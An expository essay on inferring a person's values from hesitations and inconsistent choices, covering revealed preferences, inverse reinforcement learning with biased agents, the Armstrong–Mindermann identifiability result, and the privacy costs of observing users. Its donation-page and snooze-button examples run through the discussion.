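# Inferring a person's values from their hesitations and contradictions without surveilling them

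## What it means to read values from behaviour

Software that acts on a person's behalf needs some idea of what that person cares about. It can ask, or it can watch what the person does, including pauses and changes of mind, and infer the values behind that behaviour. Economists have inferred preferences from choices since the 1930s, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) began doing the same around the turn of the century. Two problems persist with this approach, which are that people often act against their own judgment and that being watched does them some harm.

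Suppose a woman opens a charity's donation page on a Monday evening, types $50 into the box, waits a while, and closes the page. She does the same on Tuesday and Wednesday. An assistant on her laptop has registered all three evenings, and its makers want it to help her.

At least five explanations would leave the same trace on the laptop. She may want to give but lack the will to part with the money when the moment comes. She may have real doubts about this charity, or about whether she can spare $50, in which case closing the page reflects her judgment. She may be unable to find out how much of the money reaches the people it is for. Her child may wake at nine every night and interrupt her. Or she may know about the assistant and not want it to learn what she gives. A reminder would help if she lacks the will but pester her if she has doubts. If she is missing a fact, a link to the charity's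 accounts would help, and if she is being interrupted, a form that saves what she typed would. If she minds the assistant, the best thing it can do is stop watching.

### Values, preferences and rewards

A value here is something a person would, on reflection, want to guide her choices. It can differ from what she chooses and from what she says. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, by the economist Harsanyi, makes nearly the same distinction, between actual preferences, which show in choices and statements, and informed preferences, which a person would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. A man with pneumonia who asks for the wrong medicine has an actual preference for that medicine but an informed preference for the one that works. Because informed preferences are hypothetical, an observer can only collect evidence about them, not observe them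 directly.

Harsanyi's hardest case is a drug addict who has thought it over and concluded that he would be better off without the drug, but keeps taking it. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment akrasia, or weakness of will in the everyday sense. Harsanyi sides with the addict's judgment, at least if the wish to quit seems serious, and he gives seeking medical help as the sign that it is. So even here he relies partly on behaviour, using one thing the addict does as a reason to overrule another.

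A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone does, and a stated preference is one that the person reports when asked. The simplest rule for inferring revealed preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, is that someone likes X at least as well as Y if she picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. The rule works only if her choices are consistent, which is harder to judge than it looks. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a polite dinner guest, Erna, declines the last apple in the basket. She would have taken it if there had also been an orange. She seems to contradict herself by preferring no fruit to the apple in one case and the apple to no fruit in the other, but in both cases she likes apples and dislikes taking the last piece of fruit. Some of the contradictions in anyone's record are probably of this kind, and disappear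 once the observer describes the options properly.

Economists usually assume that revealed preferences show people's true interests. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) accept this for a child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but doubt it in many other cases. They name five warning signs: the person left a default in place, the options are complicated, she has little experience of them, someone is marketing to her, or the costs and benefits fall at different times. At four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan, between 25% and 43% of staff were in the plan six months after being hired when they had to sign up themselves, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them unless they objected. People's concern for their old age is unlikely to have differed by that much, so the employees' inaction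 is weak evidence of how much they cared about it. The donation page shows several of the same signs. Closing it takes less effort than donating, the charity's appeal is marketing, and the donor pays tonight for a benefit that comes later.

AI researchers describe this in terms of reward. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much the agent wants it. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this function is easy to write for chess: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from an agent's behaviour and searches for the reward function that would explain it.

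That search needs an assumption about how wants turn into acts. The usual one is noisy rationality: people mostly pick the better option and err at random, more often when the options are close in value. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write it as a formula in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(αU). Here U is how much the person can expect to get from the action, and α measures how reliably she picks the better one. At α = 0 she chooses at random; as α grows she stops making mistakes. For two options, giving and closing the page, the formula becomes

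P(give) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αd))

where d is how much more she wants to give than not to. With α = 1, she gives half the time if d is 0, 73% of the time if d is 1, and 95% of the time if d is 3.

We can now work backwards from the three evenings to what she wants. If she wants to give, with d = 1, the chance that she closes the page three times is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27, or about 2%. If she wants not to give by the same margin, the chance is about 39%. An observer who began undecided would end up about 20 to 1 in favour of "she does not want to give". But this arithmetic assumes that the three evenings are independent, and with weakness of will, whatever stopped her on Monday is still there on Tuesday. Evans and his co-authors give the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. A model could predict the smoking well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. Modellers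 can include regular lapses like these, such as the outsized pull of immediate rewards known as hyperbolic discounting, but they then have more unknowns to estimate from the same behaviour.

### Why researchers turned to behaviour

People leave things out when asked to write down what they want, which is the obvious alternative to reading their values from behaviour. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the Stanford roboticist Dorsa Sadigh says that anyone asked what a self-driving car should do will answer that it should avoid collisions. Yet a car that puts safety above everything drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh has often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stalled for something like a plastic bag in the wind. People mostly omit the things they take for granted,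 but those things show in how they drive.

IRL has worked well for recommending routes. In what Rawat and Rust believe is its largest published use, engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips in Google Maps. The function captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But route choices are easier to learn from than many others, because people drive routes often, find out quickly when they have chosen badly, and seldom regret a turn the way a smoker regrets a cigarette. Even when people are perfectly rational, many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, which Rawat and Rust count among the field's foundational problems.

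In Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI system predicted people's choices slightly better from their earlier choices than from their written instructions. In the experiment, 267 American adults made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, with real money at stake. They then wrote instructions for an AI system that would choose on their behalf, and made 13 more choices. The system (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) predicted 74% of the later choices from the earlier ones, 71% from the written instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions, provided they were not easy ones. When an AI model wrote the instructions from a participant's choices, accuracy rose to 73%, so the information could be put into words, but participants struggled to do it. Participants also didn't know which method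 suited them. Where one method did better than the other, 56% picked the better one, which is statistically no better than chance.

A lead of three percentage points is modest, and a lottery doesn't tempt anyone to break a resolution. Ellis and Huang warn that when people favour the present, their choices may differ from their statements, and it may then be unclear which preference is the true one. Participants also made their choices in a short session, knowing that an AI system would use them, so the result supports collecting a small, agreed sample of choices much more strongly than it supports following someone around.

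Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped to found inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), states the larger hope most clearly. AI systems today pursue objectives that people fix in advance. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argues that this is a mistake, because people can almost never specify their objectives completely and correctly. Russell would instead build machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Behaviour here includes choices, inaction, requests, commands and permissions, so an answer to a question counts too. In Russell's formal version, the assistance game, a robot must maximise a reward function that the human knows and it does not. Unlike in plain IRL, the robot's presence affects what the human does, so she may act to teach it or, one should add, to hide from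 it.

The uncertainty gives an assistant a reason to ask, as the Quanta article illustrates with a robot deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel room. The robot estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, and +10 on average, while doing nothing is worth 0. Booking without asking therefore has an expected value of 10. If the robot asks first, she turns down the room whenever she would dislike it, so every negative outcome becomes 0. If all values in the range are equally likely, the expected value rises to 18. An assistant that cannot tell which of the five explanations holds at the donation page is in a similar position. Asking is probably better than guessing that the person's will is weak and sending reminders.

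Russell acknowledges several obstacles to inferring preferences from behaviour. The loser of a chess game made a mistake somewhere, but a machine that assumed perfect rationality might well conclude that the loser wanted to lose. Preferences also change, and a machine could gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment (2026)* criticises developers who train language models on people's preferences for treating those preferences as a substitute for values, and as uniform and fixed. Russell's essay lists surveillance among the misuses of present-day AI, but its open problems leave out another obstacle, which is what a person gives up by supplying all this evidence.

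### Observing, recording and inferring

"Watching" someone can mean observing, recording or inferring, and the three are worth distinguishing. Observing is registering what she does as she does it, recording is keeping it, and inferring is drawing a conclusion about her that she did not state. The browser has to register the woman's keystrokes to show them in the box on the donation page, but it can discard them when she closes the page. The pattern of three evenings exists only if something recorded what she did on Monday and Tuesday. The conclusion that she cannot afford it is an inference, and it does not necessarily follow from the record.

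The amount of data a company holds about a person doesn't determine how much anyone infers from it. In *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, Ogbogu (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a single Reddit post that complained of waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". The model correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre, though the writer had only meant to complain about a commute. Ogbogu argues that such inferences do a harm of their own, which rules about collecting and storing data do not address. That seems right at least in the sense that deleting the log of the three evenings does not undo a conclusion someone has already drawn from it.

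The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* defines surveillance as "close and sustained attention" to a particular person for a particular reason, which excludes idle people-watching from a café table. Continuity is therefore one feature of surveillance. With software, three others matter: whether the system keeps what it registers, whether it gives its operator knowledge about the user that she cannot see or check, and whether other people can use the results. If the woman's husband sees her shut the laptop on Monday and guesses that she is worried about money, he has observed her and drawn an inference, but nobody would call it surveillance. An assistant that logs every page for months, hides its conclusions from her and passes them to advertisers has all four features. Most products fall somewhere between, so it is more useful to ask how much of each feature a design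 has than whether it counts as surveillance. The degree also affects the evidence, because people who believe they are being watched may hold back from things they would otherwise do (a chilling effect).

Whether a flow of information wrongs someone depends on more than how much is shared. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a new benchmark for privacy, contextual integrity, which is met when information about a person flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Sharing a patient's medical history with her doctor fits those norms, but sharing the same facts with her employer would not.

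To apply the test in *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider ask who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it is shared. If the woman presses the button and the charity learns that she gave $50, the flow fits the norms of giving. If an advertiser gets the abandoned $50 as a clue to her income, the flow breaches those norms. Probably no settled norm covers sending the length of her pause to an assistant meant to help her live by her values. When a flow breaches a norm or no norm covers it, they call for a further evaluation that weighs the effects on the people concerned, moral and political principles, and the purposes of the setting.

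For an assistant that learns values from behaviour, that evaluation means checking whether the gain in understanding justifies the observation it needs, and whether the assistant could get the same gain with less. At the donation page, it might instead ask her one question on Wednesday evening, whether she would like any help, which she is free to ignore. Her answer could be wrong or incomplete, as the instructions from Ellis and Huang's participants often were. Months of logs would be worth keeping only if they improved on her answer by enough to justify the extra observation.

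## Learning preferences from people whose choices are systematically biased

Three closed donation pages looked like strong evidence against wanting to give because the calculation allowed only for random errors. Researchers have tried to improve on this by modeling particular biases. If an observer knows that a person tends to give in to whatever is close at hand, the observer can treat a lapse as evidence about temptation as well as about what the person wants. This can work well, at least with simulated people, when the observer knows what form the bias takes.

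The baseline is still noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(αU), where U is its expected utility. With two options, the natural logarithm of the odds equals α times the gap in expected utility. If a smoker who wishes to quit smokes on 95 days out of 100, her odds of smoking are 19 to 1, and the logarithm of 19 is about 2.9. The inferred preference for smoking is therefore 2.9 units if α is 1, and 0.29 if α is 10. No positive α makes the gap favor not smoking. Under this model, a person prefers whatever she does more than half the time, and more data of the same kind only strengthens that conclusion. The nicotine patches she bought on Sunday don't change the result, because the model can account for the purchase only as a slip or as a separate taste for patches.

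### Hyperbolic discounting

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that people discount the future exponentially, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value, where γ is between 0 and 1. Each extra step of waiting then reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, and a person's preference between two rewards never reverses as they draw nearer. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that only exponential discounting rules out such reversals.

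Behavioural scientists have long argued that hyperbolic discounting fits people better. It gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + kd), where d is now the delay and k sets how steeply the weight falls. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. With k = 1, tomorrow's $110 is discounted to $55, so she takes the $100 today. A month ahead, the $110 is discounted to $3.44 and the $100 to $3.23, so she prefers the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

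The same thing can happen on the way to lunch. Suppose a doughnut is worth 4 to a woman and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 7, and that the road to the café runs past the doughnut shop. With k = 1, her valuations change like this as she walks:

| Steps to doughnut | Steps to meal | Doughnut, discounted | Meal, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
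| 0 | 2 | 4.00 | 2.33 |

She sets off for the café and still prefers it two steps from the shop, but one step from the door she has changed her mind. Under exponential discounting, the ratio between the last two columns would be the same in every row.

How she handles this depends on whether she expects it. A naive planner assumes that her later self will weigh the options as she does now, while a sophisticated planner predicts the change of mind and plans around it. In the model, the two differ in a single number, the delay they use when they imagine standing at the shop door. The naive planner still counts it from today, whereas the sophisticated planner resets it to zero, as it will be when she gets there.

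Evans and his co-authors built a small grid of streets to show how naive and sophisticated people behave. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest road to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar tastes, takes a longer road that avoids the shop. An identical doughnut shop is slightly nearer to the start, in another direction, so Alice would have gone there if she had wanted a doughnut all along.

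If the doughnut is still worth 4, k is still 1, there is no noise, and the nearer shop is just under three steps away, Alice's choices put bounds on the value of the meal. Setting off for the café shows that the meal is worth more than about 6 to her, because its value discounted over five steps must exceed the doughnut's, which is about 1. Giving in at the door shows that it is worth less than 12, because its value discounted over two steps must be below the doughnut's 4. She therefore values the meal at between about 6 and 12, which is more than the doughnut she ate.

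If Beth's detour adds two steps, the meal has to be worth more than 8 for her to take it. It also has to be worth less than 12, or she could have walked safely past the shop. The detour narrows the range because it takes extra steps. But a sophisticated planner with the values in the table, 4 and 7, would not find the detour worth it. She would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop and look like someone who simply prefers doughnuts.

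### Inferring values, beliefs and biases together

These ranges all depend on k. If k were 0.1, Alice's reversal would put the meal's value between 4.6 and 4.8, and if k were 3, between 6.4 and 28. At k = 0, no values would produce a reversal. So an observer who doesn't know how impatient Alice is must infer her impatience and her tastes at the same time.

Evans and colleagues do this with Bayesian inference. Their model describes a person by her utilities, her beliefs about the world, her discount rate k, her noise level α, and her type (whether she discounts and, if so, whether naively or with foresight). Each restaurant has an immediate utility and a delayed one, so a doughnut can be pleasant to eat but less pleasant afterwards. The program takes a grid of possible combinations within set limits and treats them all as equally likely at first. For each combination, it calculates how probable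 the observed path would be and multiplies that by the starting probability. This gives a probability for every combination, which can be used to work out, for example, how likely it is that she prefers the café.

Beliefs matter because a choice based on a false belief can look like an unusual preference. Suppose a noodle shop on Beth's longer road is closed. She may have taken that road to avoid the doughnuts, or she may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. The program considers both explanations. Her path suggests that she likes noodles if she probably thought the shop was open, but it gives no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

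In the case most relevant to the smoker, the program received three observations of the same person. She ate at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once, when she took the longer road. The program gave a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that she preferred the café, and this rose when it started with a lower probability of high noise. A model without the bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Accounting for a known bias can therefore reverse the preference that most of someone's choices suggest, though a probability of 0.59 is a weak basis for acting on her behalf.

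Three experiments compared these inferences with human judgment. In the first, 120 people saw two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the café, then saw either Alice's path or Beth's and rated several explanations for it. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and to avoiding it for Beth. In the second, people saw no earlier episodes and explained the paths in their own words (31 for Alice, 40 for Beth). Without the earlier evidence of a preference for the café, false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation, both in people's explanations and in the model.

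In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% said that she preferred the café. The paper presents this as a majority that agrees with the model. But its margin of ±7 points includes an even split, and if each judge gave one answer, the usual 95% margin for 50 people would be about twice as wide. The diner was fictional, so there was no right answer to compare theirs with. The judges' answers show that the program's reasoning about temptation resembles ordinary human reasoning. Evans and his co-authors list a better standard than human judgment as a priority for later work.

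Even an observer who knows exactly how a person is biased and can watch her choices without limit may not be able to determine her values. Skalse and Abate give the example of a woman deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1 to her, exercising −16, the later benefits 30 and going home 0. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at first, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. A sophisticated planner would foresee this and not buy. A third type, which they call resolute, would stick to the original plan and exercise.

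A second woman might enjoy owning the card (+1), mildly dislike exercise (−1.5) and get little out of it (+1). As a naive planner, she would value buying at 1 and exercising at −1, each against 0 for going home, just as the first woman does. The two would therefore buy and skip at the same rates, including their random slips. Yet without discounting, the first would gain 13 by buying the card and exercising, while the second would do best to buy the card and stay at home. An assistant that nagged both to exercise would be right about only one of them. Skalse and Abate prove that such a counterpart exists for nearly any environment and any reward function. An observer could tell these two women apart by offering a card that doesn't give access to a gym, or by asking them.

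### Why a biased person can be easier to read

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. They modelled different biases by altering one part at a time of the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a situation by adding the next reward to the value of the situation that follows. Changing the probabilities gave them optimists, pessimists and people who overrate their control over events. Changing the discounting gave them short-sighted people and hyperbolic discounters. Other changes produced random error, loss aversion, and a tendency to judge an experience by its best moment.

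They then simulated these people in 20 small random worlds, each with ten situations and two possible actions. An observer who knew each person's exact bias tried to work out which of 64 reward functions that person had. Given enough data, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the observer learned more than from a perfectly rational person, and the observer learned the most from moderately optimistic people.

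Short-sighted planning can reveal more about a person's preferences by making her actions depend more on what she wants. In one simulation, a driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, and the observer doesn't know which of four weights she puts on keeping up her speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the two cars whatever the weight, so the observer learns almost nothing and still gives the true weight a probability of about 25%. If she plans three steps ahead, she merges when she cares little about speed, but starts to overtake off the edge of the road when she cares a lot. After watching her, the observer gives the true weight a probability of about 50%.

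Random error can help in the same way. Suppose one option is worth 0 and another is worth 1, 2 or 3. A rational person always picks the better one, so her choices never show how much better it is. Under noisy rationality with α = 1, she picks it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so an observer can infer the value from the frequency. But the mathematical result assumes that the observer knows these frequencies exactly. Telling 88% from 95% with odds of 20 to 1 would take something like 70 to 100 choices, all made under the same conditions, so learning the value this way may require a lot of watching.

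*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives a related result for people still learning how to get what they want. If the observer assumes only that a learner's regret fades with practice, her behaviour shows which action she prefers in each situation but not, in general, how she ranks the others. If her errors follow noisy rationality, the observer can bound how far the inferred reward function is from the true one.

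All this depends on having the right model. In the simulations, treating a biased person as merely noisy could leave the observer worse off than if it had not watched at all. But Chan and colleagues found that an observer that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength did better in many cases than one that assumed only noise. An observer that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another also did better than one that assumed only noise.

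### Learning the bias from data

If nobody can list all of a person's biases in advance, a program might learn them from her behaviour. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this by using a neural network to model the planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. Once the network could imitate a person's planning, they used it to infer the rewards that would best explain what she did.

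The method needs assumptions, since an unrestricted planner can make any reward function fit any behaviour. Shah and his co-authors assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption because people may well have different biases in different areas of life. They also assume either that her planning is close to optimal or that her reward function is already known for some tasks, so the program can learn her biases from those. Outside a simulation, someone would have to supply those reward functions, most obviously by asking her what she wants.

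They tested the idea on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, with 8,000 demonstrations per experiment. The simulations used six kinds of planner, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, each with and without random noise. Each method was scored by the reward a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. On average, assuming that everyone was optimal scored 67%, and assuming that everyone was noisily rational scored 80%. Learning the planner scored nearly 90% when some of the rewards were known, and about 85% when the planner was only assumed to be near-optimal. For noisy naive discounters, who most resemble the smoker, learning from known rewards scored 98.5%, compared with 77% for assuming they were noisily rational.

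But the neural network planned imprecisely. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98% of the reward, while the learned planners recovered only 86% to 87%. The exact algorithm had no model of naive discounters' bias, but it still recovered 96% when their choices were free of noise, because they usually ended up near what they valued anyway. With noisy discounters, it recovered only 48%. Shah and his co-authors concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the bias. The version that used no known rewards recovered almost nothing unless it started from the assumption that the person was near-optimal.

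That failed version was also the best at predicting behaviour. In new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves while recovering under 3% of the reward. The exact algorithm predicted 26% of the moves and recovered 98% of the reward. Part of the gap arises because several moves are often equally good, so a program can infer someone's goal correctly and still predict the wrong move. Even so, a company that tested such a system only on how well it predicted users' behaviour could easily choose the version that was worst at inferring their values.

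### How far the models have reached real people

Some recent work studies real people instead of simulated ones. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of limited foresight to the choices of 52 people who steered a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who drove on a simulated highway. Standard IRL assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. The new method assumes that they look a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number can vary from moment to moment. It predicted 65% of actions in the pedestrian task, compared with 55% for the standard method, and 72% in the driving task, compared with 63%.

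A program that copied the participants, with no account of their goals, did better still, at 69% and 79%. The reward functions from the old and new methods agreed with each other nearly as well as two runs of the same method did. Adding the limit on foresight seems to have improved the account of how people planned much more than it changed the account of what they wanted. The method did, to some extent, separate what people wanted from what they did. Its reward function favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten combinations of road position and traffic that the researchers examined, while the participants more often waited in six of them.

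The games had a score, so the participants' aims were fairly clear from the start, and nothing tempted them to act against their own judgment. Although the model was not designed to detect anxiety, people whose inferred foresight varied less tended to report more of it. The link was weak (a correlation of −0.30) and no longer statistically significant after Kim and colleagues allowed for how well people played, and they warn against using it for diagnosis. Still, a system that models someone's biases to learn her goals may also produce guesses about her mental health.

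Economists have studied temptation more directly. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, a 2020 draft that appeared in 2025, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov study a simplified relative of hyperbolic discounting with two parameters. δ is ordinary patience, and β is an extra penalty on every reward that isn't immediate. A reward one step away has weight βδ, and a reward two steps away has weight βδ². They show that any β and δ can explain a person's choices if her utilities are chosen to match, so choices alone can't reveal the two values. To estimate them, the economist needs circumstances that change a person's future prospects without changing what she gets today.

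Even then, the estimates don't separate β from δ well. Someone with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 gives tomorrow a weight of 0.63, and so does someone with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.7. The first is much more prone to reversals and might welcome help keeping to her plans, while the second is mostly impatient. The two differ over longer delays, but a realistic amount of data may not show the difference clearly. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking directly for preference reversals, or for people's willingness to restrict their own future options. For an assistant, a few well-chosen observations like these might be more informative than months of ordinary choices.

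*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) studied borrowers who could repay a loan in set instalments. Those who would not have chosen the instalments benefited from them anyway, which is what one would expect of people who put off repaying and don't foresee that they will. But a standard survey measure of present bias predicted neither who chose the instalments nor who benefited in this way. The measure used hypothetical questions and has known weaknesses, so it may have missed a bias that was there. Still, an assistant that assumed present bias because it fitted the borrowers' behaviour would have had no support from this survey.

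Other work has moved to more realistic settings but still uses simulated people. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) inferred which hazards a driver tends to overlook, using ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. About 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough. The other cars followed paths that real drivers had taken, but the 215 drivers being studied were simulated, and the researchers already knew their goals. In a simpler grid environment, the method had trouble detecting a tendency to ignore parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that even a biased planner usually paid attention to them. If the same is true of people, some of their most dangerous biases will rarely show in their behavior.

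In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) also had artificial users judge how a robot moved through a crowd. When the users overweighted rare accidents and weighed losses more heavily than gains, a program that modelled both tendencies recovered their goals better than one that did not. When the users had no such bias, the simpler program did better. Allowing for a bias that a person doesn't have therefore makes the inference less accurate, at least when data are scarce.

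Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, applied the idea to training language models on people's preferences. Their method uses a second model to assess whether each judgment looks biased, and gives less weight to those that do. With simulated feedback in which three judgments in four were biased, the trained model chose the unbiased answer 68% of the time, against under 2% with ordinary training. But the test used questions with a correct answer, such as whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist, and there is no such answer to whether someone should give $50 to a charity. Horter and her co-authors acknowledge that letting a language model discount what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

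Simulations dominate this field because the researcher wrote the reward function and can check the answer against it. They are good for ruling out methods, since a method that fails on a simulated smoker, even when given his discount rate, has little hope with a real one. They can also show whether a given kind of behaviour contains the information needed to infer preferences at all. But simulated people discount hyperbolically because a programmer chose that formula, whereas a real smoker may be tempted one day and misinformed the next, and may later change her mind about quitting. Chan and colleagues explain that they did not test their ideas on human volunteers because they would have needed to know each volunteer's true reward function, which they could have got only from her behaviour or her own account. Both may be biased, so the researchers would have had to assume which biases were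 at work, and if they had assumed wrongly, the test could have confirmed their mistake.

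## Why behaviour alone cannot show which choices are mistakes

Every method in the previous section needed an assumption about how people go wrong, whether hyperbolic discounting, random noise or near-optimal planning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer always needs such an assumption. Without one, even a complete record of what a person does, and would do in any other situation, is consistent with every possible set of wants.

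### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann's model splits a person into a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The person's foresight, impatience, forgetfulness and bad habits all belong to the planner. A pair (p, R) is a possible account of her if p(R) equals her actual policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π perfectly, which sets aside the problem of having too little data. The observer can already predict everything she will do, so watching her for longer adds nothing.

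Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R. The proof is a planner that ignores whatever reward function it receives and always produces π. Because this works for every R, any reward function is a possible account of what she wants.

Consider a man who presses snooze every morning. Most people would guess that he wants to get up and that the warmth of the bed gets the better of him. But these accounts fit too:

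| Planner | Reward for snoozing | Reward for getting up | How he chooses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Presses snooze whatever he wants | Never |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Never |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Every morning |

All of these explanations predict his behaviour perfectly, but the right way to help him depends on which one is true. If he is indifferent, nothing an assistant does matters to him. If he is greedy, the assistant could press the button for him, and if he is anti-greedy, it should take the button away.

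Setting the alarm the night before doesn't show that he wants to get up, because the accounts cover his whole policy. The greedy planner's reward function gives 1 to whatever he does in each situation, so it rewards him for setting the alarm and again for ignoring it. The anti-greedy version gives −1 to both. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

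An assistant in this position can't guarantee good results. Its regret is the gap between the most reward the man could have had and the reward its actions bring him. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function fits everything he does and makes its regret at least half the largest possible. Suppose it decides each morning whether to wake him, and he values one outcome at 1 and the other at −1. A wrong decision loses 2, so always waking him or never waking him could lose 2 every day. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average whichever he prefers, and no other strategy has a better worst case. The bound doesn't show how often the worst case occurs. In the NIPS reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), a referee pointed out that Everitt and others had already proved the bound in 2017, for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. The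 referee thought the 2018 paper's main contribution was its argument about simplicity.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

Any account that fits the man's behaviour, including the reasonable one, produces his policy when its planner is applied to its reward function. A program for the account therefore becomes a program for the policy with one short extra step, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest account that fits. Only a few more lines are needed to turn the policy into any of the accounts in the table. For the indifferent planner, those lines would amount to "always do this, and set every reward to zero". All three accounts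 in the table are therefore about as simple as an account can be. In a short talk on the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to make people fully rational, so that every decision anyone makes is the best one available.

If the reasonable account (p, R) fits the man's behaviour, so does its reverse, (−p, −R). The planner −p reverses the sign of its reward function and then does what p would do, so the two minus signs cancel. In the reversed account, the man wants to sleep late, his mind turns this into a wish to get up, and the warmth of the bed overrides that wish. This account is strange, but it is only two minus signs longer than the reasonable one, and someone who believed it would give him the opposite kind of help.

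These results assume a sensible programming language, since in a contrived one the reasonable account could be written as a single character. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. The argument still works for the indifferent planner, and for the other two if planners can read the reward function's code.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable account is much more complex than the ones in the table. Their main argument is that it has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. One referee objected that the submitted version assumed this extra complexity without justifying it, but found the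 reply convincing. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people.

The argument has a further gap, because the shortest program that produces complicated behaviour could itself contain a complicated account of it. If the man's snoozing really does come from a wish to get up and a weakness for warm beds, the shortest program for his policy may contain both. The accounts in the table would then be slightly longer, since they would have to contain that program too. Physicists face a similar choice between real laws and a "law" that lists everything that happens, and preferring simple theories has served them well. This seems a fair objection to the conjecture, but it would leave the reasonable account only two minus signs shorter than its mirror image. With so small a difference, which account is shorter could depend on the programming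 language.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

None of this makes inference impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few "normative assumptions", combined with enough data, will be sufficient. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and no amount of observed behaviour can supply them. They note that people routinely judge each other to be irrational, and often agree on those judgments. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, people must share some of these assumptions, and an assistant might be able to use them too.

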